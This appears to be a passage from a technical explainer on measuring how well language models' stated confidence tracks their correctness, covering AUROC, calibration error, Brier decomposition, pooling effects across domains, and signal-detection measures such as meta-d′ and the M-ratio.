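Models' predictions do not always improve as they work. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 actions (such as running a command) for each, and asked for a new estimate after every action and again after the model submitted its work. Only four of the ten had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first action. Anthropic's Sonnet models improved early on and then got worse. They quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on the tasks they went on to fail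 also gradually rose, which eventually closed the gap. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without.

The overconfidence can be very large. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%.

These results come from long coding tasks and from models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may not hold for newer models answering short legal questions. They do show that the firm shouldn't mix predictions made before an attempt with those made after it. If it asked the model for its confidence before it answered physics questions but after it answered legal ones, the firm could mistake an effect of timing for a difference between domains. The firm should ask afterwards when deciding which finished answers to check, but it has to ask first when deciding whether to give the model a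 job at all. Asking about a whole domain, without a specific question, is a different task.

### How far the methods agree

These methods do not all seem to measure the same thing. Across 20 models, the rank correlation between stated confidence and a measure combining keep-or-withdraw choices with bets was .00, so models that did well on one did not tend to do well on the other. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a correlation of −.07 between stated confidence and the keep-or-withdraw choices alone, and +.07 on a second sample of MMLU questions.

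In all three results, the models made their choices on one set of questions and stated their confidence on another, so the difference in questions may explain some of the disagreement. Noise in the stated confidence probably doesn't explain it, because the AUROCs from the two MMLU samples, which had few questions in common, correlated at .88. But nobody has repeated the keep-or-withdraw test, so its scores could be noisy. With 20 models, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.45 to .45. The two methods may therefore be moderately related, but the result rules out using one as a substitute for the other.

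In some models, withdrawals and stated confidence differed widely in how well they tracked errors. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, right or wrong, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of .769. Google's Gemma 3 12B withdrew answers in a way that tracked its errors, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of .505. On 37% of the questions R1 got right, it both withdrew its answer and bet that the answer was correct.

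Kumaran and colleagues avoided the problem of different questions by collecting token probabilities and phrases for the same answers. They then checked whether each predicted if a model would decline the question when given the option. Both did. The phrases were worse at identifying wrong answers but added information that the probabilities lacked, so neither method fully replaces the other.

The firm should therefore test the method it will use in its daily work, with the same prompt. To compare law with physics, it has to use the same method for both.

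### Models that keep or withdraw everything

A model has an AUROC of .5 if it keeps all its answers or withdraws them all, and it scores .5 on average if it decides at random. The firm can't tell from the score alone which problem it has, and the remedies differ. An overly cautious model may need a different prompt, whereas random choices are useless.

Personality testing has a similar difficulty, because some people tick "true" for every statement. Clinicians therefore check for such patterns before they interpret the results. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli adapts this idea into a screen for confidence reports, which works as follows:

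1. Leave out questions the model didn't answer and any confidence that the software filled in.
2. Calculate the share of right answers the model withdrew. At 50% or more, the model may be withdrawing indiscriminately.
3. Calculate the share of wrong answers it kept. At 95% or more, it may be confident about everything.
4. Check whether it withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones, which would mean that its confidence points the wrong way.
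5. If none of these problems appears, call the signal Valid only if the model withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by a statistically significant margin.

A model is Invalid when there is strong evidence for one of the problems, and Indeterminate when there is too little evidence either way. The last step matters because random choices can pass the others. In simulations of a model that kept a random 80% of its answers, an earlier version of the screen without this step rated the signal Valid about half the time. With the step, this happened in 2% to 3% of runs.

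Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models on 452 two-option questions. Fifteen models were Valid, four were Indeterminate and one, DeepSeek-R1, was Invalid. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, but it made only six errors, too few to tell whether its withdrawals were related to correctness. Earlier papers in the series gave different results because of a scoring error, and the November 2026 version replaces them.

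Two of the Indeterminate models seemed confident about everything: Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27. Both made too few errors to meet the screen's threshold, which requires the lower end of the 95% interval for this share to be above 90%. For a model that keeps all n of its errors, the lower end is n/(n + 3.84), which first passes 90% at 35 errors. A model that keeps 95% of its errors needs 139. The other two Indeterminate models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no extreme tendency to keep or withdraw answers, but their withdrawals didn't measurably track their errors.

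These labels are tentative. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same label at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also settled several of the screen's rules while working with the same data, so it still needs to be tested on new models or questions.

The screen requires each stated confidence to be classed as high or low, and the choice of cutoff largely determines the result. With a cutoff of 50, 24 of the 33 models in the MMLU study were Invalid, because nearly all their answers counted as highly confident. With a cutoff of 90 or 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 were Valid. The firm should therefore fix the cutoff in advance, ideally at the level below which it plans to check answers. The standard for passing is also low, since Gemma 3 12B was Valid at a cutoff of 95 despite an AUROC of .505, which is close to chance.

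### Numbers supplied by the software

Skipping the first step of the screen produced two striking but false findings, one of them about GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In the 33-model study, a program extracted each confidence by looking for the word "Confidence" followed by a number. If that failed, it took the first suitable whole number in the reply, or recorded 50 if there was none.

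GPT-oss-120B often gave no confidence, so 980 of its 1,500 recorded values were the default of 50. Cacioli at first took these for the model's own reports and described an unusual failure in which confidence varied widely but barely predicted correctness, with an AUROC of .530. The raw replies later showed that the model had never given a confidence of 50. After Cacioli removed the defaults and two unreadable answers, the AUROC on the remaining 518 questions was .800.

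The default lowered the AUROC so much because the program gave it to right and wrong answers alike. About two thirds of the model's answers were tied at 50, and these ties outweighed the differences among the rest. The AUROC of .800 applies only to the remaining questions, not to the full test. Those questions are not a random sample, because the program had filled in 59% of the confidences in natural science but 74% in factual recall. The model may also have left out its confidence more often on certain kinds of question, and no correction can recover what it would have reported.

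The other false finding was about DeepSeek-R1, which declined to answer 71 of 72 free-text questions. The software logged these refusals as answers that the model had kept and bet on, and the grader then marked them wrong. R1 therefore appeared most confident when it was mistaken, a claim Cacioli has withdrawn.

The patent firm can avoid both errors by having its software leave a blank whenever it can't find a confidence, and by counting the blanks for each model and domain. The firm should also save the full replies so it can check that the software recorded the model's final confidence and not an earlier one. On 82 MMLU questions, the program had recorded a confidence from partway through R1's reasoning that R1 later revised. Using the final figures changed R1's AUROC only from .769 to .766, but they averaged 5 points higher on those questions, enough to matter if the firm were measuring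 bias.

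## Separating overconfidence from the ability to tell right answers from wrong

Once the patent firm has a grade and a genuine confidence for every answer, it can work out what the confidence is worth. Suppose it takes on some medical work too, and asks the model 100 questions in each of its three domains. The model gets 80 right in each, but its confidence differs:

| Domain | Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
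|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% | 60 | 5 |
| Law | 60% | 20 | 15 |
| Physics | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Medicine | 100% | 60 | 5 |
| Medicine | 70% | 20 | 15 |

The medical confidences are the legal ones plus ten points. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | Law | Physics | Medicine | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.5 points | 0 | +9.5 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 2.5 points | 0 | 9.5 points | 0 |
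| Brier score | .1325 | .1600 | .1415 | 0 |
| Type 2 AUROC | .75 | .50 | .75 | 1 |

Physics is perfect on the first two measures and worst on the last two.

### Bias and calibration error

If cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, written as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over N answers

bias = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)

In law, the model gave 65 answers at 90% confidence and 35 at 60%, so its average confidence was 79.5%, half a point below its accuracy of 80%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the gap in law is indistinguishable from zero, but the model does seem overconfident in medicine.

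Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. A model that says 100% for half its answers and 60% for the rest, and gets 80% of each half right, has no bias even though both figures are 20 points out. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and ignoring the direction of the gap in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

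n_b is the number of answers in bin b. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used ten bins. The model with the two wrong figures has an ECE of 20 points. In law, the model is right on 92.3% of the answers it gives 90% confidence and 57.1% of those it gives 60%. The weighted average of the two gaps between confidence and accuracy is 2.5 points.

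ECE averages the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, ignoring their direction, so chance alone can make it positive. On tests of 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that gave 65 answers at 90% confidence and 35 at 60% would have an average ECE of about four points, so an ECE of 2.5 points is not evidence of miscalibration.

More seriously, ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In an example from *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a model is 80% accurate and gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Every error can be identified from its confidence, yet its ECE is 16 points, while the uninformative confidence in physics has an ECE of zero.

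Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that calibration error (ECE) was only weakly correlated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). The correlation was close to zero when another model estimated the confidence from the wording of the answer.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* offers less convincing evidence that a better-calibrated model can be worse at telling right answers from wrong. Cacioli found that Llama 3 8B Instruct had a lower ECE than Mistral 7B (.089 against .112), while Mistral scored higher on a measure of sensitivity that assumes bell-shaped distributions. But Llama had the higher AUROC (.773 against .713), and it stayed ahead (.833 against .792) after Cacioli corrected the grader, which had rejected many of Mistral's wordy answers.

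### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores .25. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Brier introduced the score in 1950, and Murphy published the now standard way of splitting it into components in 1973. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that weather forecasters have relied on this split for decades, while machine learning researchers often report only the total score.

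*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split in a few lines. Take all the answers with the same confidence p, and let q be the share of them that are right. Their average squared gap is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q. A model with an 80% chance of being right therefore gets its best expected score by saying 80%, and statisticians call scores with this property proper. If w is the share of answers at each confidence and a is the overall accuracy, averaging over all the confidences gives

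Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, but only approximate for bins that contain a range of confidences.

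| | Law | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | .0006 | 0 | .0096 |
| Resolution | .0281 | 0 | .0281 |
| Uncertainty | .1600 | .1600 | .1600 |
| Brier score | .1325 | .1600 | .1415 |

Law and medicine differ only in reliability. Physics has no calibration error, but it has no resolution either.

In this example, the uninformative confidence has the worst Brier score, but it could have the best if the informative confidence were more biased. Fleming and Lau describe a person who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right and rates every right answer 90% and every wrong one 80%. The ratings identify all the errors, but they are so high that the Brier score is .262. Rating every answer 60% would give a better (lower) score of .240 without identifying any errors.

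Fleming and Lau add that more widely spaced ratings would increase this person's resolution. But it is already at its maximum of .24 under their own formula, which uses only the accuracy at each rating and not the rating itself. For the same reason, resolution doesn't measure whether confidence is higher where accuracy is higher. If the model swapped its two confidences in law, assigning 60% to the answers it gets right 92% of the time, its resolution would still be .0281.

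### Type 2 AUROC

The AUROC does depend on direction. It compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

In law there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 of them, the two tie in 600, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 100. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (900 + 300) / 1,600 = .75. If the model swapped its two confidences, the AUROC would drop to .25. In physics every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is .50.

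Adding ten points to every confidence doesn't change their order, so the AUROC for medicine is also .75. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes this as a key advantage of the AUROC over correlations between confidence and accuracy.

But because the AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, it can't show whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A firm that reads the medical confidences literally would trust those answers too much, and the AUROC of .75 would not reveal the problem. Servajean and Servajean argue that calibration and sensitivity both matter, so the firm should report bias and AUROC together. Accuracy is 80% in all three domains here, but comparisons between easier and harder domains also need a correction for difficulty.

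### Why subtraction repairs medicine but not physics

If the firm subtracts ten points from every medical confidence, it gets exactly the legal pattern, with almost no bias and the same AUROC. No such formula can separate right answers from wrong ones in physics, because the model states 80% confidence in every answer and the formula would change them all by the same amount. To separate them, the firm needs new information, for example from token probabilities or repeated samples.

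Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, show that calibration can improve greatly even when a model has little ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite questions about sounds and images, then had it estimate the probability that each answer was right. After they corrected these estimates with a logistic curve fitted on separate questions, the ECE was 0.7 points, compared with 25 points for the same estimates rescaled to span 0–1. Yet the AUROC of the original estimates was only .58. They warn that a corrected confidence that barely varies from the average accuracy can have an excellent ECE and an AUROC no better than chance.

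A correction for medicine may also be wrong elsewhere. If the firm subtracted ten points in law as well, the model would become 10.5 points underconfident there. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a model's sensitivity was similar on two sets of factual questions but its calibration was very different. The stated confidence of the open model Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of .825 on TriviaQA and .812 on EntityQuestions. But the model was right 73% of the time on the first and 27% on the second, and its ECE rose from 17.8 to 52.9 points. A correction fitted on TriviaQA would be far too small for EntityQuestions.

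Extreme overconfidence can also remove the information needed to correct it. If the medical confidences were 40 points above the legal ones instead of ten, right and wrong medical answers would both have a confidence of 100%. The AUROC would drop to .50, and subtraction could not restore the difference.

### Answering only when confident

Sensitivity lets the firm choose which answers to use. If it uses only the 65 legal answers with 90% confidence, 60 of them are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 92%. But 35 questions then go unanswered, including 20 that the model got right. The firm could instead have a person check those 35 answers, which would catch 15 of the 20 errors. In physics, the firm could only pick 35 answers to check at random, which would catch seven errors on average.

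If the firm uses the more confident group of answers in each domain, it gains as much in medicine as in law. But if it uses the same cutoff for both domains, bias affects the result. When the firm uses every answer with a confidence of at least 70%, accuracy in law is 92%, but in medicine every answer passes and accuracy stays at 80%. The firm has to correct the bias first or set a separate cutoff for each domain.

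Ghinassi and colleagues summarise this kind of selection by rejecting the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remain at each step. This average depends heavily on the starting accuracy, so a domain can score well just because its questions are easy. The firm should compare domains by how much accuracy improves when it rejects the same share of answers in each.

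### What a pooled score mixes together

A model that gives every answer in a domain the same confidence, like the earlier one that gave 90% in law and 60% in physics, can still have a respectable pooled AUROC. If the two figures are instead 90% and 50%, each matches the model's accuracy in that domain, and there are 100 questions from each, the AUROC is .50 within each domain but about .74 when the domains are pooled. The model's confidence reflects its accuracy in each domain but doesn't indicate which answers within a domain are right.

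Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that shows where the .74 comes from:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. The two domains together have 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which make 8,400 pairs. In 3,400 of them (40%) both answers come from the same domain, and these are all ties, so they score .50. In the other 5,000, the right answer has the higher confidence 4,500 times, for a score of .90. The weighted average is .74.

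Selective answering over the pool looks impressive for the same reason. Keeping the more confident half of the answers raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, but only because the firm has stopped using the model in the domain where the model is weaker.

The pooled score also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of the questions came from the stronger domain, the AUROC would fall from .74 to .65 even though the model hadn't changed.

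Pooling can also hide a weak domain, as it did with natural science in Cacioli's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first example, the pooled AUROC for law, physics and medicine is .72, even though confidence in physics is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Pooling questions from different domains can lower a model's AUROC even when its confidence perfectly separates right from wrong answers within each domain. Suppose a model's confidence in law is 95% when it is right and 94% when it is wrong, and in physics 75% and 74%. If it is equally accurate in both domains, pooling equal numbers of questions gives an AUROC of only .75, because the model is more confident in its wrong legal answers than in its right physics answers.

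Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such effects in 11,019 answers from the open model Stable LM 2 12B across four tasks. They compared 35 ways of estimating uncertainty, two at a time. On the half of the data they held back for confirmation, one method beat the other in all four tasks in 239 comparisons. In 66 of these, the losing method came out ahead on some mix of the same four tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method so that its scores had the same distribution in every task.

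The count of 66 depends on the grading, which was crude. One task accepted an answer only if it was identical to the key. The researchers found 62 reversals in one half of the data, but only 13 of them held up on the confirmation half under all three grading methods they tried.

Ghinassi and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed when AUROC was averaged over their four groups of questions instead of pooled. Accuracy in the groups ranged from about 40% to over 80%. For Gemini's answers, a method that measures how much repeated answers differ had the best pooled AUROC (.637), but its average was .602, below the .610 of a method that checks each reasoning step against the sounds and images. When the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 estimated the probability that its own answers were right, its AUROC was .698 pooled and .656 averaged. The researchers attribute this difference to the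 model giving higher confidence in the groups where it succeeds more often.

The same problem arises within a domain when a tester samples several answers to each question, because a confidence measure may pick out the easy questions without identifying which answers to a question are right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one measure based on token scores had a pooled AUROC of .799 when right and wrong answers were compared across all questions, but only .583 when they were compared within the same question. Pairs of answers to different questions made up 99% of all pairs, so they almost entirely determined the pooled figure.

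Bulut found an even larger gap when reconstructing a published method that predicts from a model's first four tokens whether its solution to a mathematics problem will be right. The pooled AUROC was .849, but within problems it was .496, about chance. The predictions reflected which problems were hard and contained no measurable information about the particular attempt. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal state just before it answers. Its AUROC within questions was about .65, which was .07 to .24 below its overall AUROC, depending on the dataset.

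A finding pooled across domains can still hold within single domains. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains. After each task, the model rated its confidence, the effort involved and five other qualities from 1 to 10. Over all tasks, the best of the seven ratings, often effort, beat confidence by an average of 6.7 to 10.1 points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty. Within single domains, too, confidence was rarely the best predictor and effort most often was, so the pooled result does not arise only because models report more effort in harder domains.

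### Reporting the two abilities separately

The firm should report within-domain and between-domain sensitivity separately. Within-domain sensitivity is the AUROC calculated separately for each domain. To summarize it in one number, the firm can average the domain AUROCs with equal weights, as Ghinassi and colleagues do. Bulut's formula instead gives the most weight to the domain with the most pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

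Between-domain sensitivity is how well the model's average confidence separates domains where it does well from domains where it does badly. The between-group term in Bulut's formula doesn't isolate this. In the example with law, physics and medicine, pairs of answers from different domains score .75, although all three domains have the same accuracy. That score comes from the model's ability to judge individual answers in law and medicine.

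The firm can remove this influence by replacing each confidence with the average for its domain and then calculating the AUROC over pairs from different domains. The result is .50 for law, physics and medicine, and still .90 for the model whose confidences are 90% and 50%.

A model can't score high if its accuracy barely differs between domains, even if it knows each accuracy perfectly. With accuracies of 90% and 85%, a model that stated both exactly would score .61. The firm should therefore also list the average confidence and accuracy for each domain. The list would show, for example, that the model is ten points more confident in medicine than in law for no good reason, which can't be seen from the score of .50. The level and shape errors of a model's claims about whole domains summarise the same kind of comparison.

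The number the firm needs depends on the decision. It needs the AUROC within physics to choose which physics answers to check, and the accuracy in physics to decide whether to use the model for physics at all. If it combines the answers from all subjects and checks the least confident first, both abilities help. Movahhedrad and colleagues say that a pooled AUROC suits this use, where one score ranks answers from every group, but the firm has to calculate it for the mix of questions it gets.

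Measuring between-domain sensitivity also requires many domains, no matter how many questions each one contains. A model that assigned its average confidences at random would rank two domains correctly half the time and three domains one time in six.

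## Correcting for how hard each domain is

In the example with law, physics and medicine, the model got 80% of the questions right in every domain, so the firm could compare the AUROCs directly. In practice, accuracy is rarely the same across domains. If the model gets 90% right in law and 60% in physics, its AUROC will usually be higher in law, even if it judges its own answers equally well in both.

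### Why easier domains score higher

Suppose every question has two options, and the model either knows the answer or picks at random. It always reports high confidence when it knows and low confidence when it guesses. Out of 100 legal questions, it knows 80 and guesses 20, and half the guesses are right, so it answers 90 correctly. Out of 100 physics questions, it knows 20 and guesses 80, so it answers 60 correctly.

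All the wrong answers have low confidence. In law, 80 of the 90 right answers have higher confidence than any wrong one. The other 10 tie with the wrong answers and count half, so the AUROC is (80 + 5) / 90 = .94. In physics it is (20 + 20) / 60 = .67. Yet the model couldn't have reported its confidence any better in either domain. Guggenmos explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that even an ideal observer can't predict which guesses will turn out to be right, so the AUROC falls as the share of guesses grows.

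The right figure for choosing which physics answers to check is still .67. But the gap between .94 and .67 means that the model needs to learn more physics, not that it lacks insight into how well it knows physics.

### d′ and the criterion

The standard correction comes from signal detection theory and needs a task with two possible answers. The firm might show the model an invention and an older document, and ask whether the document already discloses the invention. Suppose the model answers yes for 84% of the documents that disclose the invention (the hit rate) and for 16% of those that don't (the false-alarm rate).

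The theory assumes that each document produces some amount of internal evidence, x, in favour of "yes". Across the documents that disclose the invention, x follows a bell curve. Across the others it follows a second curve with the same width but a lower average. The model says yes whenever x is above a fixed point called the criterion, c. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′. Neither curve is visible from outside, but Servajean and Servajean give the formulas that recover both quantities from the answers:

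d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Here d′ is 2 and c is 0, so the criterion is halfway between the peaks.

If a more cautious prompt lowered the hit rate to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%, the two z values would be .5 and −1.5. The criterion would move to .5, but d′ would still be 2. With equal numbers of both kinds of document, accuracy would fall from 84% to 81%, even though the model could tell them apart as well as before. The correction therefore uses d′ instead of accuracy.

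### From d′ to meta-d′

An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer. If x is just above the criterion, "yes" is about as likely to be wrong as right, and the observer should be more confident the further x lies from the criterion on either side. Once we know d′, we can therefore calculate how confident an ideal observer would be on its right and wrong answers.

Barrett and colleagues give the general equations. For an observer with no preference for yes or no, who reports high confidence whenever x is more than a distance k from the criterion, they reduce to:

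share of right answers with high confidence = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

share of wrong answers with high confidence = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When d′ = 2 and k = 1, the observer is highly confident in .500/.841 = 59% of its right answers and .023/.159 = 14% of its wrong ones.

Suppose the firm's model also has a d′ of 2 and is highly confident on 59% of its right answers, but on 30% of its wrong ones. To find its meta-d′, we put 59% and 30% on the left of the two equations and solve for d′ and k, which gives a d′ of about 1.24 and a k of about .78. This d′ is the model's meta-d′, so its M-ratio is 1.24 / 2 = .62. The model gets 84% of the documents right, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who gets 73% right.

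Most models favor one of the two answers. Barrett and colleagues note that the overall shares of confident right and wrong answers then no longer determine a single d′. The fit therefore uses separate shares for the "yes" and "no" answers, and gives the imaginary observer the same ratio of criterion to d′ as the model. If the model has a criterion (c) of .5 and a d′ of 2, c/d′ is .25, so an imaginary observer with a d′ of 1.24 must have a criterion of .31. This leaves four equations with three unknowns (meta-d′ and a confidence cutoff on each side). They usually have no exact solution, so software looks for the values that fit the data most closely. A longer confidence scale adds cutoffs and shares to fit, but the method stays the same.

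The correction works because an ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 at any level of difficulty, while its AUROC changes a great deal. These figures assume no leaning and a finely graded confidence scale:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | .66 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | .80 | 1 |
| 3 | 93% | .90 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues give the usual interpretation, in which an M-ratio below 1 means that confidence is less informative than the evidence behind the answer would allow, and a ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information that wasn't used to answer. The second case could happen if a model noticed a mistake after answering.

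### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured d′, M-ratio and AUROC for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The first was the sentiment task described earlier, with 20,000 sentences. In the second, the models judged whether each of 10,000 sentences came from speech or writing. In the third, they judged whether a "the" had been deleted from each of 10,000 sentences. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

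| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | .86 | .87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | .69 | .80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | .90 | .85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | .87 | .73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | .65 | .63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | .77 | .67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | .83 | .77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | .71 | .57 |
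| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | .69 | .55 |

All nine M-ratios were below 1. When the researchers compared different models on the same task, the M-ratio and the AUROC mostly led to the same conclusion, because the models' d′ values were usually similar. The two measures diverged in comparisons of one model across tasks, which is how domains are compared. GPT-5's AUROC fell from .87 on sentiment to .73 on speech and writing, but its M-ratio barely changed. Across all nine results, the AUROC followed d′ closely (rank correlation of .90).

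AUROC and M-ratio can give opposite rankings. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral had on speech and writing (.80 against .67), but a lower M-ratio (.69 against .77). DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better because sentiment was the easier task, but Mistral made better use of the evidence it had.

The AUROCs probably fell partly because the models used fewer confidence levels, and not only because of difficulty. The models used the full scale only for sentiment, and Mistral essentially used just two of the five levels elsewhere. Fewer levels create more ties, which pull the AUROC towards .50. On speech and writing, GPT-5's meta-d′ was 2.00, and an ideal observer with that d′ and a fine scale would have an AUROC of .80 instead of .73. The M-ratio is less affected because the fit accounts for the cutoffs.

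### Where the M-ratio goes wrong

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people making two-choice judgments about images. From the hardest condition to the easiest, the AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18, a slight overcorrection. Guggenmos found a similar small decline in a much larger collection of experiments. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, instead of dividing meta-d′ by d′, works much worse. Guggenmos gives the example of someone who picks confidence ratings at random. Their meta-d′ is 0 on every task, so the difference equals −d′, and their metacognition looks worse the better they do at the task.

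The M-ratio also depends a little on someone's overall confidence. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to be higher, their M-ratios rose by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. If the firm's model is more confident in law than in physics, the extra confidence alone could slightly raise its M-ratio in law.

Very hard tasks cause a bigger problem, because dividing by a small d′ magnifies errors. If d′ and meta-d′ are both 2 and the firm's estimate of d′ is .15 too low, the M-ratio comes out at 1.08 instead of 1. If both are .5, the same error gives 1.43. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy. In simulations by Guggenmos, M-ratios from two sessions of 250 trials correlated at only .2 when accuracy was 60%.

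Very easy tasks also make measurement difficult, because they produce few errors. Barrett and colleagues advise against using meta-d′ when any of the rates in the calculation is below 5% or above 95%. Servajean and Servajean doubled the number of sentences for the sentiment task because d′ was above 3. Guggenmos recommends an accuracy of about 80% and at least 400 trials per person.

A firm with one model can't average over many subjects, as psychologists can, so 400 questions are far too few to give it a precise figure for each domain. With 10,000 sentences, the 95% interval for GPT-5's M-ratio on speech and writing ran from .81 to .92. With 400, the interval would be about five times as wide, or ±.28, and that margin is larger than any difference between tasks in the table.

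Rahnev and Guggenmos also warn that mixing easy and hard questions inflates the M-ratio, for the same reason that pooling domains can inflate the AUROC. Most domain tests mix the two. If the physics questions range from school exercises to research problems while the legal ones are all of similar difficulty, physics may get the higher M-ratio for that reason alone. The firm can reduce this inflation by sorting the questions into bands of similar difficulty and comparing domains within each band.

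The usual calculation also assumes that both distributions are bell curves of the same width. The model that either knows or guesses breaks this assumption. It is never highly confident in a wrong answer, but in the equations above the share of confident wrong answers is more than zero for any finite d′. Its meta-d′ is therefore infinite, even though its only insight is knowing when it is guessing.

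Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, point out that people's confidence on general-knowledge questions can show this pattern. They calculated how much an answer and its confidence together reveal about the correct option when accuracy is 70% and the two options are equally common. This is .12 bits if every answer has the same confidence, .18 bits for an ideal observer with bell-shaped evidence (an M-ratio of 1), and .40 bits for an observer that either knows the answer or guesses. An M-ratio of 1 is therefore only about a fifth of the way from the minimum to the maximum possible at that accuracy. They propose a measure, relative metainformation, that places a result between these two limits without assuming bell-shaped evidence.

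### Open-ended questions have no d′

The firm's real questions rarely come with two options. If it asks who invented the transistor, the model doesn't choose between two kinds of stimulus, so there is no d′ to divide by. An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* used the M-ratio for such questions, but the current version argues that the M-ratio can't work for them.

Calculating an M-ratio requires two kinds of stimulus. For open-ended answers, testers usually treat right answers as one kind and wrong answers as the other. The model's confidence then has to serve as both its decision and its confidence rating. With eight confidence bins, for example, the top four count as a decision of "right" and the bottom four as "wrong". The software calculates d′ from how well the two halves separate right answers from wrong ones, and meta-d′ from how well the bins within each half separate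 them.

Both numbers now come from the same table of confidence against correctness. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, both numbers estimate the distance between those curves, so their ratio is about 1 however well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the widths differ, the ratio moves away from 1, but this reflects the shape of the curves, not how efficiently the model judges itself. Cacioli's data support this, since ranking the models by this method's M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by the ratio of the two widths (a correlation of .95).

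Servajean and Servajean, by contrast, say that testers can apply meta-d′ to open-ended questions by relabelling the answers as correct or incorrect. They warn that some of the assumptions may then fail and that other researchers avoid this use of meta-d′ for that reason. Cacioli's objection still applies, because relabelling provides the table of confidence against correctness, which is all the AUROC needs, but no independent measure of how hard the task was.

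### When the rankings changed with the number format

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, shows that this use of the M-ratio can be unreliable. Quantisation saves memory by storing the numbers inside a model less precisely. While investigating a failed training experiment, Cacioli ran Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions in both a compressed format and the more precise 16-bit format.

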